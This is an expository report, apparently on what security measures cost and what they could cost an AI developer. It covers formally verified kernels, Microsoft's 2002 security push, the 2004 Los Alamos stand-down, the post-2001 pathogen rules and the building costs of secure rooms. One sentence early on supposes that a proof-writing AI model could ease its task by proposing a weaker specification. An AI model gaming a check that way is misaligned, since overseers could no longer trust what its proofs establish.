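AI could change these costs, because a language model can write proofs and a simple program can check them. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A developer could let a model make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes.

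The seL4 team forecast that a second kernel would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof. An AI model that did the whole proof would save three-quarters of the labour. It might help research even more by repairing old proofs. If it could do the year of work on the reply permission overnight, engineers could change a verified system much more often.

People would still have to decide what to prove. The checker cannot verify that a specification forbids everything it should, and a model could make its task easier by proposing a weaker specification. The mathematicians on Blacker went through about three versions of each specification and spent much of their effort deciding what to include. Someone who understands the system and its attackers has to read the final specification.

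Proofs that took little work would also have left most of Digital's problems unsolved. Lipner would still have faced export controls, old hardware and customers who wanted workstations. Independent evaluators would still need time to examine the documents and tests, although they might need less if they could rerun the proof themselves.

### From a kernel to a training cluster

The computers that train a large AI model run far more code than seL4 contains. Most training clusters run Linux, whose kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, many of them in device drivers. They also run software that moves data between thousands of accelerators, stores the results and schedules the work, as well as machine-learning platforms with many third-party components.

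Verifying ten million lines of code at the rate of the seL4 proof would take more than 12,000 person-years, not counting work on the proof tools. That is probably too low, because a larger program has more parts that can affect one another. The software would also change many times before the proof was finished.

RAND's call for formally verified systems software at its top security level is more realistic if it applies only to a small part of the cluster. A verified kernel could keep two researchers' programs apart, much as the VAX kernel was meant to separate secret from unclassified work. But the training program has to read and change the weights, and if an attacker takes control of that program, the kernel will still let the program use the weights.

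A developer could instead verify a gateway at the edge of the network. The gateway would count the data going out and block anything over the egress limit, whatever the programs inside were doing. Its rules are simple enough to state exactly, and its code could be shorter than seL4's. Researchers could rewrite their training code every day without invalidating the proof, as long as the gateway stayed the same.

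## Stopping work to repair security: Microsoft in 2002 and Los Alamos in 2004

In early 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new versions of Windows for about two months while its engineers searched the existing code for security flaws. Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled Digital's security kernel, was Microsoft's director of security assurance when Stevenson interviewed him for CODE Magazine that year. His team at Digital had tried to build a secure system from the start, whereas Microsoft already had millions of lines of Windows code in use.

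In 2004 the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which maintained American nuclear weapons without test explosions, halted almost all its work after staff reported two classified computer disks missing. Organisations rarely estimate the cost of their daily security measures, but officials did estimate the cost of this stoppage and of Microsoft's in 2002. The highest estimate for Los Alamos was three times the lowest.

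### The Windows security push

In 2001 Microsoft issued a record 60 security bulletins, which tell customers about flaws and how to fix them (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*). In January 2002 the company's chairman, Bill Gates, told employees that trustworthy software mattered more than any other part of their work. Earlier that week, a fault had stopped Windows customers from downloading a critical Internet Explorer fix for five days, according to eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*.

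The Windows division then stopped writing new code for its next server system, later sold as Windows Server 2003. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the suspension would last for the month of February. More than 70 teams left their projects that month for security training, according to a timeline from eWeek. Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* lists the subjects, which included code review and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a product). Engineers also learned penetration testing, in which they attack their own product in the laboratory.

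They applied these methods to Windows. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) describes two months of work on the product's design, code and documentation. Microsoft said nobody in the industry had attempted such a push before, so its staff had to develop the method as they went. This may help explain why the work took nearly twice the planned 30 days.

Gates gave that comparison in an email to customers in July 2002. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reports his other figures of more than 8,500 engineers and more than $100 million. David Thompson, the vice president in charge of Windows server products, also put the cost at $100 million, but NTCompatible quoted him as saying close to 5,000 people had stopped for all of February and March. Thurrott wrote that the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks and also delayed updates to Windows XP and Windows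 2000.

The $100 million comes to about $12,000 per person for 8,500 people over two months, or $71,000 a year. For 5,000 people, it would be $20,000 each, or $120,000 a year, which is probably closer to what an experienced developer's salary, benefits and office cost at the time. Gates may have been counting engineers who stopped for only part of the two months.

Thompson described the $100 million as person-hours, and Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, also attributed most of it to the halt in writing code. The figure is therefore mainly the pay of people who worked on security instead of new features. Thompson mentioned product delays as a further cost but gave no figure for them.

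### Later products and fewer bulletins

Microsoft postponed the release of its new server family and a test version of its SQL Server database because of the code review, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. Windows Server 2003 went on sale in April 2003, about a year after the engineers had returned to normal work. The halt itself would have delayed it by about two months, but the engineers also had to repair and retest the problems the review found. It is impossible to tell from the launch date alone how much of the delay came from security.

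MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) reported that, at the launch, chief executive Steve Ballmer spoke of a $200 million investment in trustworthy computing. This was twice the figure Gates had given nine months earlier, but it covered the wider programme as well as the halt. Microsoft was still issuing fixes for older versions of Windows that week, and customers who kept those versions gained much less from the repairs.

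Microsoft later reported that it had issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on the market, and nine for Windows Server 2003 in the equivalent period. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives different counts, 62 and 24, and says that Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, avoided drawing firm conclusions.

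A fall this large is good evidence that the new system was safer, though the count came from Microsoft, which wrote both the software and the bulletins. The fall does not show how much of the improvement came from the two-month halt. Microsoft had also begun to switch off little-used features by default, so that a flaw in one would expose fewer customers, and it could have made that change without stopping every team.

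Fewer flaws also saved money later. *What security push?*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, repeats a Microsoft employee's unverified claim that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million. If each of the 31 bulletins that Microsoft avoided would have cost that much, the company recovered almost a third of its $100 million in less than 11 months. Customers also saved money because they did not have to install those fixes.

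The push also became the basis for a permanent, standard process, which Microsoft's management approved in about 2004, according to the company's *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner explains in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that engineers now had to model threats while designing a product and scan its code with automatic tools while writing it. A team independent of the developers reviewed the product before release. The $100 million does not include the cost of this recurring work.

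In November 2023 Microsoft began a second and much larger retrofit, the Secure Future Initiative, after attackers based in China had used a breach of its email service to read US government messages, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. By April 2025 Microsoft had spent the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. The 2002 halt took at most about 1,400 person-years, assuming all 8,500 engineers stopped for two months. The latest staffing figure, the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers, comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (November 2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. A full-time equivalent can add together small parts of many people's weeks,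 so these totals do not measure how much product development the work displaced.

### The missing disks at Los Alamos

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published the fullest account of the Los Alamos stoppage, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The University of California managed the laboratory under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

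On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened. The director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with classified disks and removable drives on 15 July and declared a stand-down of the whole laboratory the next day.

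Thousands of employees had to stop their normal work and search for the disks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. Investigators eventually found that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, and employees later falsified the records to cover up the mistake. Nanos said somebody had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory dismissed two people and said it might have solved the mystery quickly if not for the false sheet.

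The missing disks had never existed, but the laboratory had a real security problem because it could not tell a stolen disk from one that was never made. During the stand-down, it destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 libraries run by security specialists. Its security problems continued, and GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) records that a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory in 2006.

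Nanos stopped work over safety as well as security, so only part of the cost of the stand-down was for security. The laboratory had reported 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, and it did not separate the cost of searching for disks from the cost of reviewing lasers and chemicals in its accounts.

The Energy Department also told its other sites to stop work with the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million. Several offices reported no cost at all, some explaining that the counting took little time or was part of their normal duties. The reported total therefore leaves out the cost of the time their existing staff spent on the work.

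### Restarting by level of risk

Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and assigned each a risk level based on the harm an accident or security breach could do.

| Risk level | Number of activities | Examples | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75 per cent by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | 83 per cent by 25 October 2004, all by 16 December |
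| 3 (high) | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | 21 per cent by 25 October 2004, 78 per cent by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May |

To resume low-risk work, each employee had to meet a supervisor and complete assigned reading and training. Teams doing riskier work had to assess themselves and then satisfy a board of senior managers and NNSA officials. The most dangerous activities needed a further independent review, and work with classified disks could resume only with the Deputy Secretary of Energy's approval.

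The reviewers found more than 3,400 problems, but only 430 of them had to be fixed before work resumed. The laboratory also exempted work it considered critical. Some explosive tests for nuclear weapons went ahead under special supervision throughout the stand-down, and a team shipped nuclear fuel to France because missing the shipping date would have cost an estimated $1 billion.

### $121 million or $370 million

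The laboratory estimated that the stand-down had cost $121 million. The NNSA estimated $370 million, which it called an upper bound. Earlier press reports gave $119 million and $367 million because they came out before both parties added costs from the final months.

The two sides disagreed about which hours to count as lost. The GAO explained both sides' methods with an imaginary unit that pays its staff $10,000 a day and spends 40 per cent of its time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk and 10 per cent on high-risk.

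| Stage of the restart | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by the NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Everything has stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Only high-risk work is still stopped | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory counted only the share of time that staff would normally have spent on the suspended work. The NNSA counted everyone in a unit as idle until all of the unit's activities had resumed. Its officials knew that this overstated the idle time, but they could not check which employees had returned to which tasks. Their count also included critical work that had never stopped.

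The laboratory and the NNSA also differed in how they counted support work, such as management and administration. Once its administrators returned to work, the laboratory treated their pay as a normal expense, even if the research they supported had not resumed. The GAO calculated that including this support would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million. Most of the remaining gap arose because the NNSA counted whole units as idle.

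Both sides had reasons to prefer their own figure. Members of Congress were asking why taxpayers should pay for the university's mistakes, and the university objected that the higher figure included millions unrelated to the closure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure*. The NNSA eventually proposed to refuse $14.3 million, including $8 million in pay for the first two days, and accepted the rest.

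Better records would have settled much of the argument. For the first five months of the stand-down, the laboratory gave its staff no separate code for recording the hours they spent on it. The laboratory said that it would have needed more than 4,000 new codes, and that creating them would have taken people away from restarting the work. The NNSA later asked employees to correct their time sheets back to October, but the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. The GAO concluded that neither estimate was accurate and recommended that laboratories track such hours from the start in future.

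The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion a year, so the lower estimate equals about three weeks of its spending and the higher one nearly ten. If output fell in the same proportion, and the whole loss occurred within one year, the slowdown factor for that year was between 1.06 and 1.23. By the same rough method, Microsoft's Windows engineers did ten months of product work in twelve, a factor of 1.2.

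### Programmes that slipped

The stand-down disrupted nuclear weapons programmes most because they relied on the dangerous facilities that reopened last. A project to refurbish the Navy's W76 warhead passed its final design review three months late, and the repair of a large X-ray machine used to study mock weapons was delayed by six months, to March 2008. In estimating the cost of the X-ray machine's delay, the laboratory included $4 million in further costs after the stand-down.

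The stoppage at Los Alamos also disrupted other organisations. Sandia National Laboratories could not make 300 neutron generators, components that every nuclear weapon needs, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The GAO put the cost at $75,000 per generator, or $22.5 million in total. The US Air Force could not speak to Los Alamos engineers about a faulty component in its satellite sensors, which contributed to a four-month delay. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent some inspectors into the field without training because the laboratory had cancelled their course.

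Managers at the laboratory and the NNSA said that almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. Only one major delivery date in the weapons programme had changed. These managers were judging their own work, but officials from the Navy, which needed the W76 for its submarines, also expected to receive it on time.

The programmes recovered partly by using up spare time in their schedules. Managers dropped less important tests, moved some work to other laboratories and left scientists less time to analyse results. Staff who ran computer simulations worked overtime. One plan required the laboratory to make a year's supply of plutonium weapon cores in ten months. When the GAO reported, the tests had produced no unpleasant surprises, but a bad result would have been much harder to deal with than before the stand-down.

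### What the staff would otherwise have done

A work stoppage is the easiest security cost to see, because it starts on a known date and the wages paid during it can be counted. But employers pay wages to get work done, and the wages are a poor guide to how much work a stoppage loses.

Some Los Alamos scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers, planned future work or caught up on low-risk projects they had been putting off. The NNSA's method counted all that time as lost. Once low-risk work had resumed, the laboratory's method assigned no cost to hours that managers classed as such work. Neither method is quite right, because a paper that a scientist writes in August instead of the following spring is still useful, but the delayed experiment may have been worth more.

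Staff pay can also understate the loss. Neither Los Alamos total included the future cost of delays to programmes, and Microsoft's $100 million did not include income from products that reached customers late. If an AI developer halts a training run, as OpenAI did in 2026, it may have to pay for idle processors. These could cost more than the pay of the researchers waiting for them, unless the company can quickly use the processors for something else.

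Delays are easier to find in work that has a timetable. The GAO reported little effect on the laboratory's chemical, environmental and energy research, partly because individual scientists managed many of those projects and few had critical deadlines. This is weak evidence that the scientists lost little, because delays to projects without deadlines could have gone unnoticed. Much exploratory AI research also has no fixed delivery date, so a manager who looked only for missed dates would overlook most of the harm from a stoppage.

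Scientists from around the world visited the Los Alamos magnet laboratory to use its powerful magnets. The laboratory sent several groups home and counted at least 135 lost magnet days for its users, where a magnet day is one magnet out of use for one day. That figure measures the lost access well, but it cannot show which experiments the visitors later completed elsewhere and which they abandoned.

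## Pathogen research after 2001: security rules and papers per dollar

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States put every laboratory that worked with certain dangerous microbes and toxins under the same security rules. Most of these laboratories published their research, so outsiders could compare their output before and after. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, made this comparison for anthrax and Ebola research. They estimated that US funding per paper rose roughly two to five times. But the government also greatly increased total funding at about the same time, so the rules may account for only part of the rise.

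### What the rules required

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. He told the supplier that his home was a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when Harris rang to complain about slow delivery, and police found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, explains that no law prohibited Harris from acquiring plague, and that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

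From 1997, laboratories that sent or received any of 42 listed "select agents" had to register with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but laboratories that only stored them did not. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because of this exemption.

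The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred "restricted persons" from handling select agents. Restricted persons included convicted criminals, users of illegal drugs, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and most foreign nationals from countries that the State Department considered supporters of terrorism.

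The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use, and allowed federal officials to inspect laboratories. A laboratory could give access only to people with a legitimate need, and had to send their names and fingerprints to the government for a background check. It also had to secure its premises, keep an inventory and follow federal procedures for every transfer. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study of anthrax and Ebola papers, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same room.

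By 2009 the list had more than 80 entries, all subject to the same security procedures. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) argued that such a long list drew attention away from the most dangerous agents and could make the country less secure. The government later put 13 agents in a top tier with extra requirements, such as three physical barriers and continuing assessment of staff. Officials have published no criteria for removing an agent from the list, according to *Trimming tiers*, so a laboratory cannot easily tell when its security costs might fall.

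Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010. They confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. Nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Someone with training could also collect many of the agents from nature. The FBI identified the sender of the anthrax letters as a scientist who had worked at an Army laboratory for 30 years.

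### Counting papers

Dias and colleagues studied two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and hospital infections and is not a select agent. They removed papers that the rules would not have affected, such as reviews of earlier research, and compared the years before and after 2002. Their funding figures came from two databases of federal research awards, one kept by the National Institutes of Health and the other by RAND.

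Morse reports the averages they found. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two averages, which are rounded.

| Organism | Subject to the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

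An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 of research funding before 2002 and $333,000 afterwards. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which the select-agent rules don't cover, also became more expensive. Something other than the rules, such as rising salaries or more elaborate experiments, was probably making microbiology as a whole more expensive.

Dividing the increase for each regulated organism by the increase for an unregulated control, *Klebsiella*, is meant to remove such general changes. This leaves an increase of about 3.8 times for anthrax (5.7 divided by 1.5) and about 1.5 times for Ebola. The widely quoted range of two to five is close to the uncorrected increases, so it overstates the effect of the rules if *Klebsiella* is a fair comparison.

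*Klebsiella* is a fair comparison only if, without the rules, the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have changed in the same proportion as the cost of *Klebsiella* papers. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar paths before the change and whether anything else affected only one of them.

A control group can also keep researchers from wrongly concluding that a policy worked. *The WHO's critical bacteria list* compares papers on six bacteria in the five years before and after the World Health Organization named its research priorities. Papers increased for the three listed bacteria, but also for the three unlisted ones.

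### More papers and more authors

The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002, as did the number of scientists writing them. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the laws had not stifled research but had made it more costly, while Grant's headline was that they had hobbled it. Both claims had some basis in the same results, because the field produced more papers in total but fewer per dollar.

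Some of the harm critics predicted did not occur. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), an announcement from one of the university's programmes, notes that US scientists did not leave the field in large numbers and that no small group of institutions came to control it. More organisations took part after 2002, and they wrote more papers together. The US Army became much more collaborative.

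However, more authors also left select-agent research, while turnover did not rise among scientists working on *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A fast-growing field takes on many students, so the new money may have raised turnover as well as the rules.

Some results for international work conflict with the idea that security rules hindered it. American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together after 2002, although Grant's article gives the impression that cooperation fell for both Ebola and anthrax. Cooperation fell only in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, the work that limits on access and transfers should have affected least. Scientists may have avoided anthrax altogether out of caution, or foreign partners may have left for unrelated reasons.

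### What else changed in 2002

Anthrax and Ebola research came under new security rules and received much more funding within a short period. Dias and colleagues adjusted for the extra funding by counting papers per dollar. This assumes that the tenth million dollars should buy as many papers as the first. If the best laboratories already had grants, the new money may have gone to researchers with less experience or weaker ideas.

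A surge in funding also lowers papers per dollar for a while, even if researchers remain just as productive. Suppose that every $1 million produces ten papers three years later, and that funding jumps from $1 million a year to $5 million. For the first three years, the field receives $5 million a year but still publishes only ten papers a year. Then it publishes 50 a year. Over the first six years, it publishes 180 papers for $30 million, or six per million. The cost of a paper appears to have risen by two-thirds, although productivity hasn't changed. The comparison with *Klebsiella* would correct for this only if funding for *Klebsiella* research had grown just as fast.

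Some of the new money may have paid for buildings. The United States had five laboratories of the highest safety level before the 2001 attacks, and by 2009 it had at least 15 operating or under development, according to the National Research Council. If the databases included construction grants, they would have counted them as research funding, even though no papers could come from a new laboratory until it opened.

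The type of research may also have changed. Morse objects that the study did not consider which experiments people were doing, or the rising cost of buying laboratory animals and keeping them in high-containment laboratories. New vaccines against diseases such as Ebola needed animal trials, because it would be unethical to infect people to test them. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, explain that trials meant for regulators need more staff and paperwork than ordinary experiments and compete with them for the same rooms. Such a trial may cost millions and lead to one paper, but it may also lead to a licensed vaccine.

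Morse also mentions that universities were making scientists charge more of their own salaries to research grants. This objection is weaker because the change probably affected *Klebsiella* research too, in which case comparing with that control group would remove most of the effect. Morse had a stake in the rules, since he worked for the CDC, which enforced them, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version. His point about animal experiments is still sound.

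Secret research can also distort papers per dollar, because Dias and colleagues counted only the open literature. If the databases included money for any classified work, the ratio would fall without any loss of research. A scientist who left a sensitive finding out of a paper would not change the count, but other scientists would lose the result.

The rules alone also don't easily explain the difference between the two pathogens, because the same rules applied to both. Laboratories working on Ebola may already have had strict controls before 2002 and so had less to add. Anthrax research may also have received more of the new money after the letters, in which case some of the anthrax increase was unrelated to security.

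*Klebsiella* is a poor control for the funding surge because it was neither a select agent nor a major concern in biological defence. *Salmonella* might have been better, because the CDC classed it as a possible bioterrorism agent but it was not on the select-agent list. If *Salmonella* research received new defence money without the security rules, a fall in its papers per dollar would show how much the money alone could explain.

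Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were uncertain. Their study is good evidence that select-agent research became more expensive, but much weaker evidence of how much the rules contributed to the increase.

### Waiting, paperwork and lost collections

Interviews and surveys give better evidence of how the rules caused delays. Dias and colleagues telephoned scientists to check their findings against the scientists' experience. Nearly all complained about paperwork, and they said the restrictions on transfers and laboratory access slowed collaboration. Some told Casman that their work took twice as long. That would be a slowdown factor of two, but it rests on what a few people remembered.

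Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that clearance to enter a laboratory of the highest safety level took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter a laboratory one level lower and begin training. Nine months is a quarter of a three-year grant, though the newcomer could do other work while waiting. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample, taken from an American soldier who had died, from Germany. The Army added its own rules to those in the two laws, so a university scientist might have waited less.

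Shurtleff and colleagues report that medical and psychological screening usually took one to two months, and that a background investigation took three to 24 months, depending on the institution and the clearance. Only then could someone start training in the laboratory. Much of that training was for safety, such as learning to work in a pressurised suit, and people would have needed it even without security rules.

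In a survey conducted by Sandia National Laboratories in 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select-agent researchers said they had used research funding for required security upgrades. That money would have been listed as research funding in the awards databases. But a laboratory buys most of its locks and cameras once, so this part of the cost per paper should have fallen after the first few years. More than 20 per cent of the researchers also said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

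The National Academies wanted a separate category of federal funding for these security costs, according to their press release *Securing biological select agents and toxins will require developing a culture* (2009). This would have protected research grants and recorded how much was spent on security. The National Research Council also recommended that the programme regularly evaluate its effects on research, including unintended effects.

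In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators said that these agents should be regulated, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That fear could discourage someone from starting a project even if the paperwork would take only a few days.

Some laboratories gave up research material as well as time. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that curators had destroyed many collections of microbes to avoid registering them. Morse replied that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money. A destroyed strain may be impossible to replace, so counting later papers would miss much of this loss.

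Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, heard of institutions that had limited the number of people in their select-agent programmes, cut back visits by outside scientists or stopped the research. Review committees also spent time on proposals that turned out not to fall under the policy. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to say how common these effects were. They also found little or no quantitative data on the scientists and knowledge lost, so eight years after the study by Dias and colleagues, there was still little data against which to check its findings.

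### Repeating the measurement at an AI developer

An AI developer could make a better comparison because it decides when each team adopts a new security measure. It could introduce the measure to its teams in random order over several months and use the teams still waiting as the comparison group. If managers chose the order, they would probably start with the team that had the most valuable secrets. That team might also be growing fastest, as anthrax research was, which would make its results just as hard to interpret.

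The teams would have to be fairly independent of one another. If compartmentalisation stops one team from discussing its work, other teams lose those conversations too. Output would then fall in both groups, and the comparison would understate the harm.

Published papers would be a bad measure of output because a developer that tightens security will publish less even if its researchers discover just as much. The developer could instead record the time from a proposed experiment to its result, or how much a team improves a model with a fixed amount of computing power. It would have to start recording months before it tightened security. It could also log proposals that researchers drop because of the new security rules, though the log would miss ideas that nobody bothered to propose.

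The developer should also keep the team's resources steady during the trial, or give the comparison teams any increase it receives. If a team receives twice as many processors in the month it moves behind an air gap, its experiments per dollar may fall simply because it has not yet learned to use them all.

A study also has to be clear about when the rules changed, because the select-agent rules arrived in stages. The first law passed in October 2001 and the second in June 2002. Holders had to declare their agents by 10 September 2002, according to *New Select Agent Documents*, an archived government page. The old regulation lapsed in February 2003, and the government completed the new ones in 2005. A study that splits the years at 2002 therefore treats some partly regulated years as if the rules were fully in force.

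Later additions to the list gave researchers clearer start dates for the security rules. Officials added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS coronavirus in 2013, and each time the affected laboratories went from no special security requirements to the full set. A study of several such additions, each compared with a similar unlisted virus, would depend much less on what happened in 2002. An AI developer can make similar comparisons by recording the day each measure begins for each team. If it introduces vetting, an air gap and a two-person rule on the same day, it can measure only their combined effect.

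## Secure rooms and perimeters: classified offices and the Los Alamos plutonium site

The US government prices its secure offices separately from ordinary ones, unlike the pathogen laboratories that paid for locks and alarms out of research grants. Figures for secure buildings are therefore better than those for most of what an AI developer would spend on security. The extra cost is also fairly small. In a worked example for 500 researchers, offices with radio shielding cost about $116 million more than ordinary ones, less than three months of the researchers' assumed pay. Waiting for security clearances could cost more than the $116 million.

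### Walls, doors and phones

Inside walls in ordinary offices often stop at the suspended ceiling, so voices carry over the top. The walls of a SCIF must run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above, with sealant along every edge on both sides. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) describes a standard wall with three layers of gypsum board and a stronger one with four, for rooms with loudspeakers or video calls. Someone outside the standard wall may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. The soundproofing is meant only to prevent accidental eavesdropping and will not stop a spy who tries to record the conversation.

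Soundproof doors are much heavier than ordinary ones and need stronger frames and hinges. The main entrance has a card reader with a keypad, a combination lock and a deadbolt. Any window less than 18 feet above the ground needs an alarm and must be as hard to break through as the wall.

Every pipe, cable and air duct makes a hole in the shell. A metal pipe can carry faint computer signals out of the building, so the builder grounds it or inserts a section that does not conduct electricity. Larger ducts need steel bars or mesh, and a hatch for inspecting them. Baffles stop voices from travelling along a duct but also obstruct the air, so engineers may have to redesign the ventilation. A fire alarm's loudspeaker can work as a microphone, so builders usually add an amplifier that passes sound into the room but not out of it.

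Radio shielding is the most expensive option. The builder places foil between the layers of gypsum board, covers the floor and ceiling with shielding material, and connects all of it to a steel door, leaving no gaps. Offices on American military bases normally don't have it. The Department of Defense warns that a site off a base, or one that shares a wall with a private tenant, may need extra protection. An AI developer renting several floors of a city tower would be in that position.

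Classified computer networks also add to the cost. Each has its own cables and equipment racks, separate from the ordinary ones, so the equipment rooms must be larger. These rooms can produce up to five times as much heat as a typical office and need separate cooling. Motion detectors connected to an alarm system with 24 hours of backup power monitor the rooms when nobody is there.

Some of the burdens recur every day. Staff leave their phones in locked cabinets outside the entrance, at least ten feet from any equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. When someone without clearance comes in to fix a light, a flashing lamp or a spoken warning has to alert everyone in the room.

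Government planners try to combine several SCIFs into a single large one, which needs fewer alarm systems and approvals. But any compartment inside it where people will discuss secrets needs its own soundproof walls. A developer that divides its researchers into many compartments would therefore save less.

### Approving the room, the company and the people

A secure room becomes a SCIF only when an accrediting official approves it. The organisation that wants one must first show that its work requires it and that no existing SCIF would do. The official must then approve a security plan before anyone awards the construction contract. In the United States, the builders must be American companies using citizens or other "US persons", such as permanent residents. A security manager inspects the site during construction and may photograph the inside of the walls before the builders close them.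 A design that exceeds or falls short of a security standard needs a waiver.

The Department of Defense lists these steps without saying how long they take. NAVFAC Washington's *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), a set of Navy training slides, gives no typical time either, but explains that accreditation starts during planning and must finish by the time the builder hands over the facility. If all goes well, most of the process overlaps with construction and adds little delay, but the builder may have to open finished walls while the staff wait if an inspector finds a fault at the end.

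The company needs separate approval, called a facility clearance, before it can handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the need must come from a specific contract, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. Officials also examine parent companies and investors for foreign influence, which could take time at an AI company with complicated ownership.

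Each employee also needs a personal clearance. The GAO reported in February 2026 that, as of early 2025, the fastest 90 per cent of initial top-secret clearances took an average of 206 days, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The government's goal was 114 days. The average for all initial top-secret clearances was higher, since the figure leaves out the slowest tenth.

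The wait may have shortened since then. In June 2026 the agency that runs the checks claimed that AI was cutting them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). But an official there said it used AI for "little tiny decisions" that staff then review, so the claim may apply only to parts of a check. In September the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

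An AI developer can avoid most of these approvals because its secrets belong to the company, not the government. It could build to the same standard without seeking accreditation. The SL5 draft uses the government's building rules in this way. The developer would then have to vet its own staff.

### The price per square foot

Under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), planners start with the price of an ordinary administrative building and add percentages for the size of the SCIF, its shielding, its location and the level of threat.

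The guidance includes a sample calculation for a SCIF of 7,500 square feet (about 700 square metres) inside an American brigade headquarters. The ordinary price is $252 per square foot. Special construction adds 80 per cent, or $202. Security administration, which includes the staff who watch the builders, adds another 90 per cent, or $227, and so costs more than the special construction. The room has no radio shielding, which would raise the extra for construction from 80 to 150 per cent.

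This guidance expired in October 2014, and building prices have risen since. Commercial figures are more recent but less reliable, because they come from the trade and are unaudited. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the consultancy Plante Moran, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often at more than $1,000. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an early 2025 article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot.

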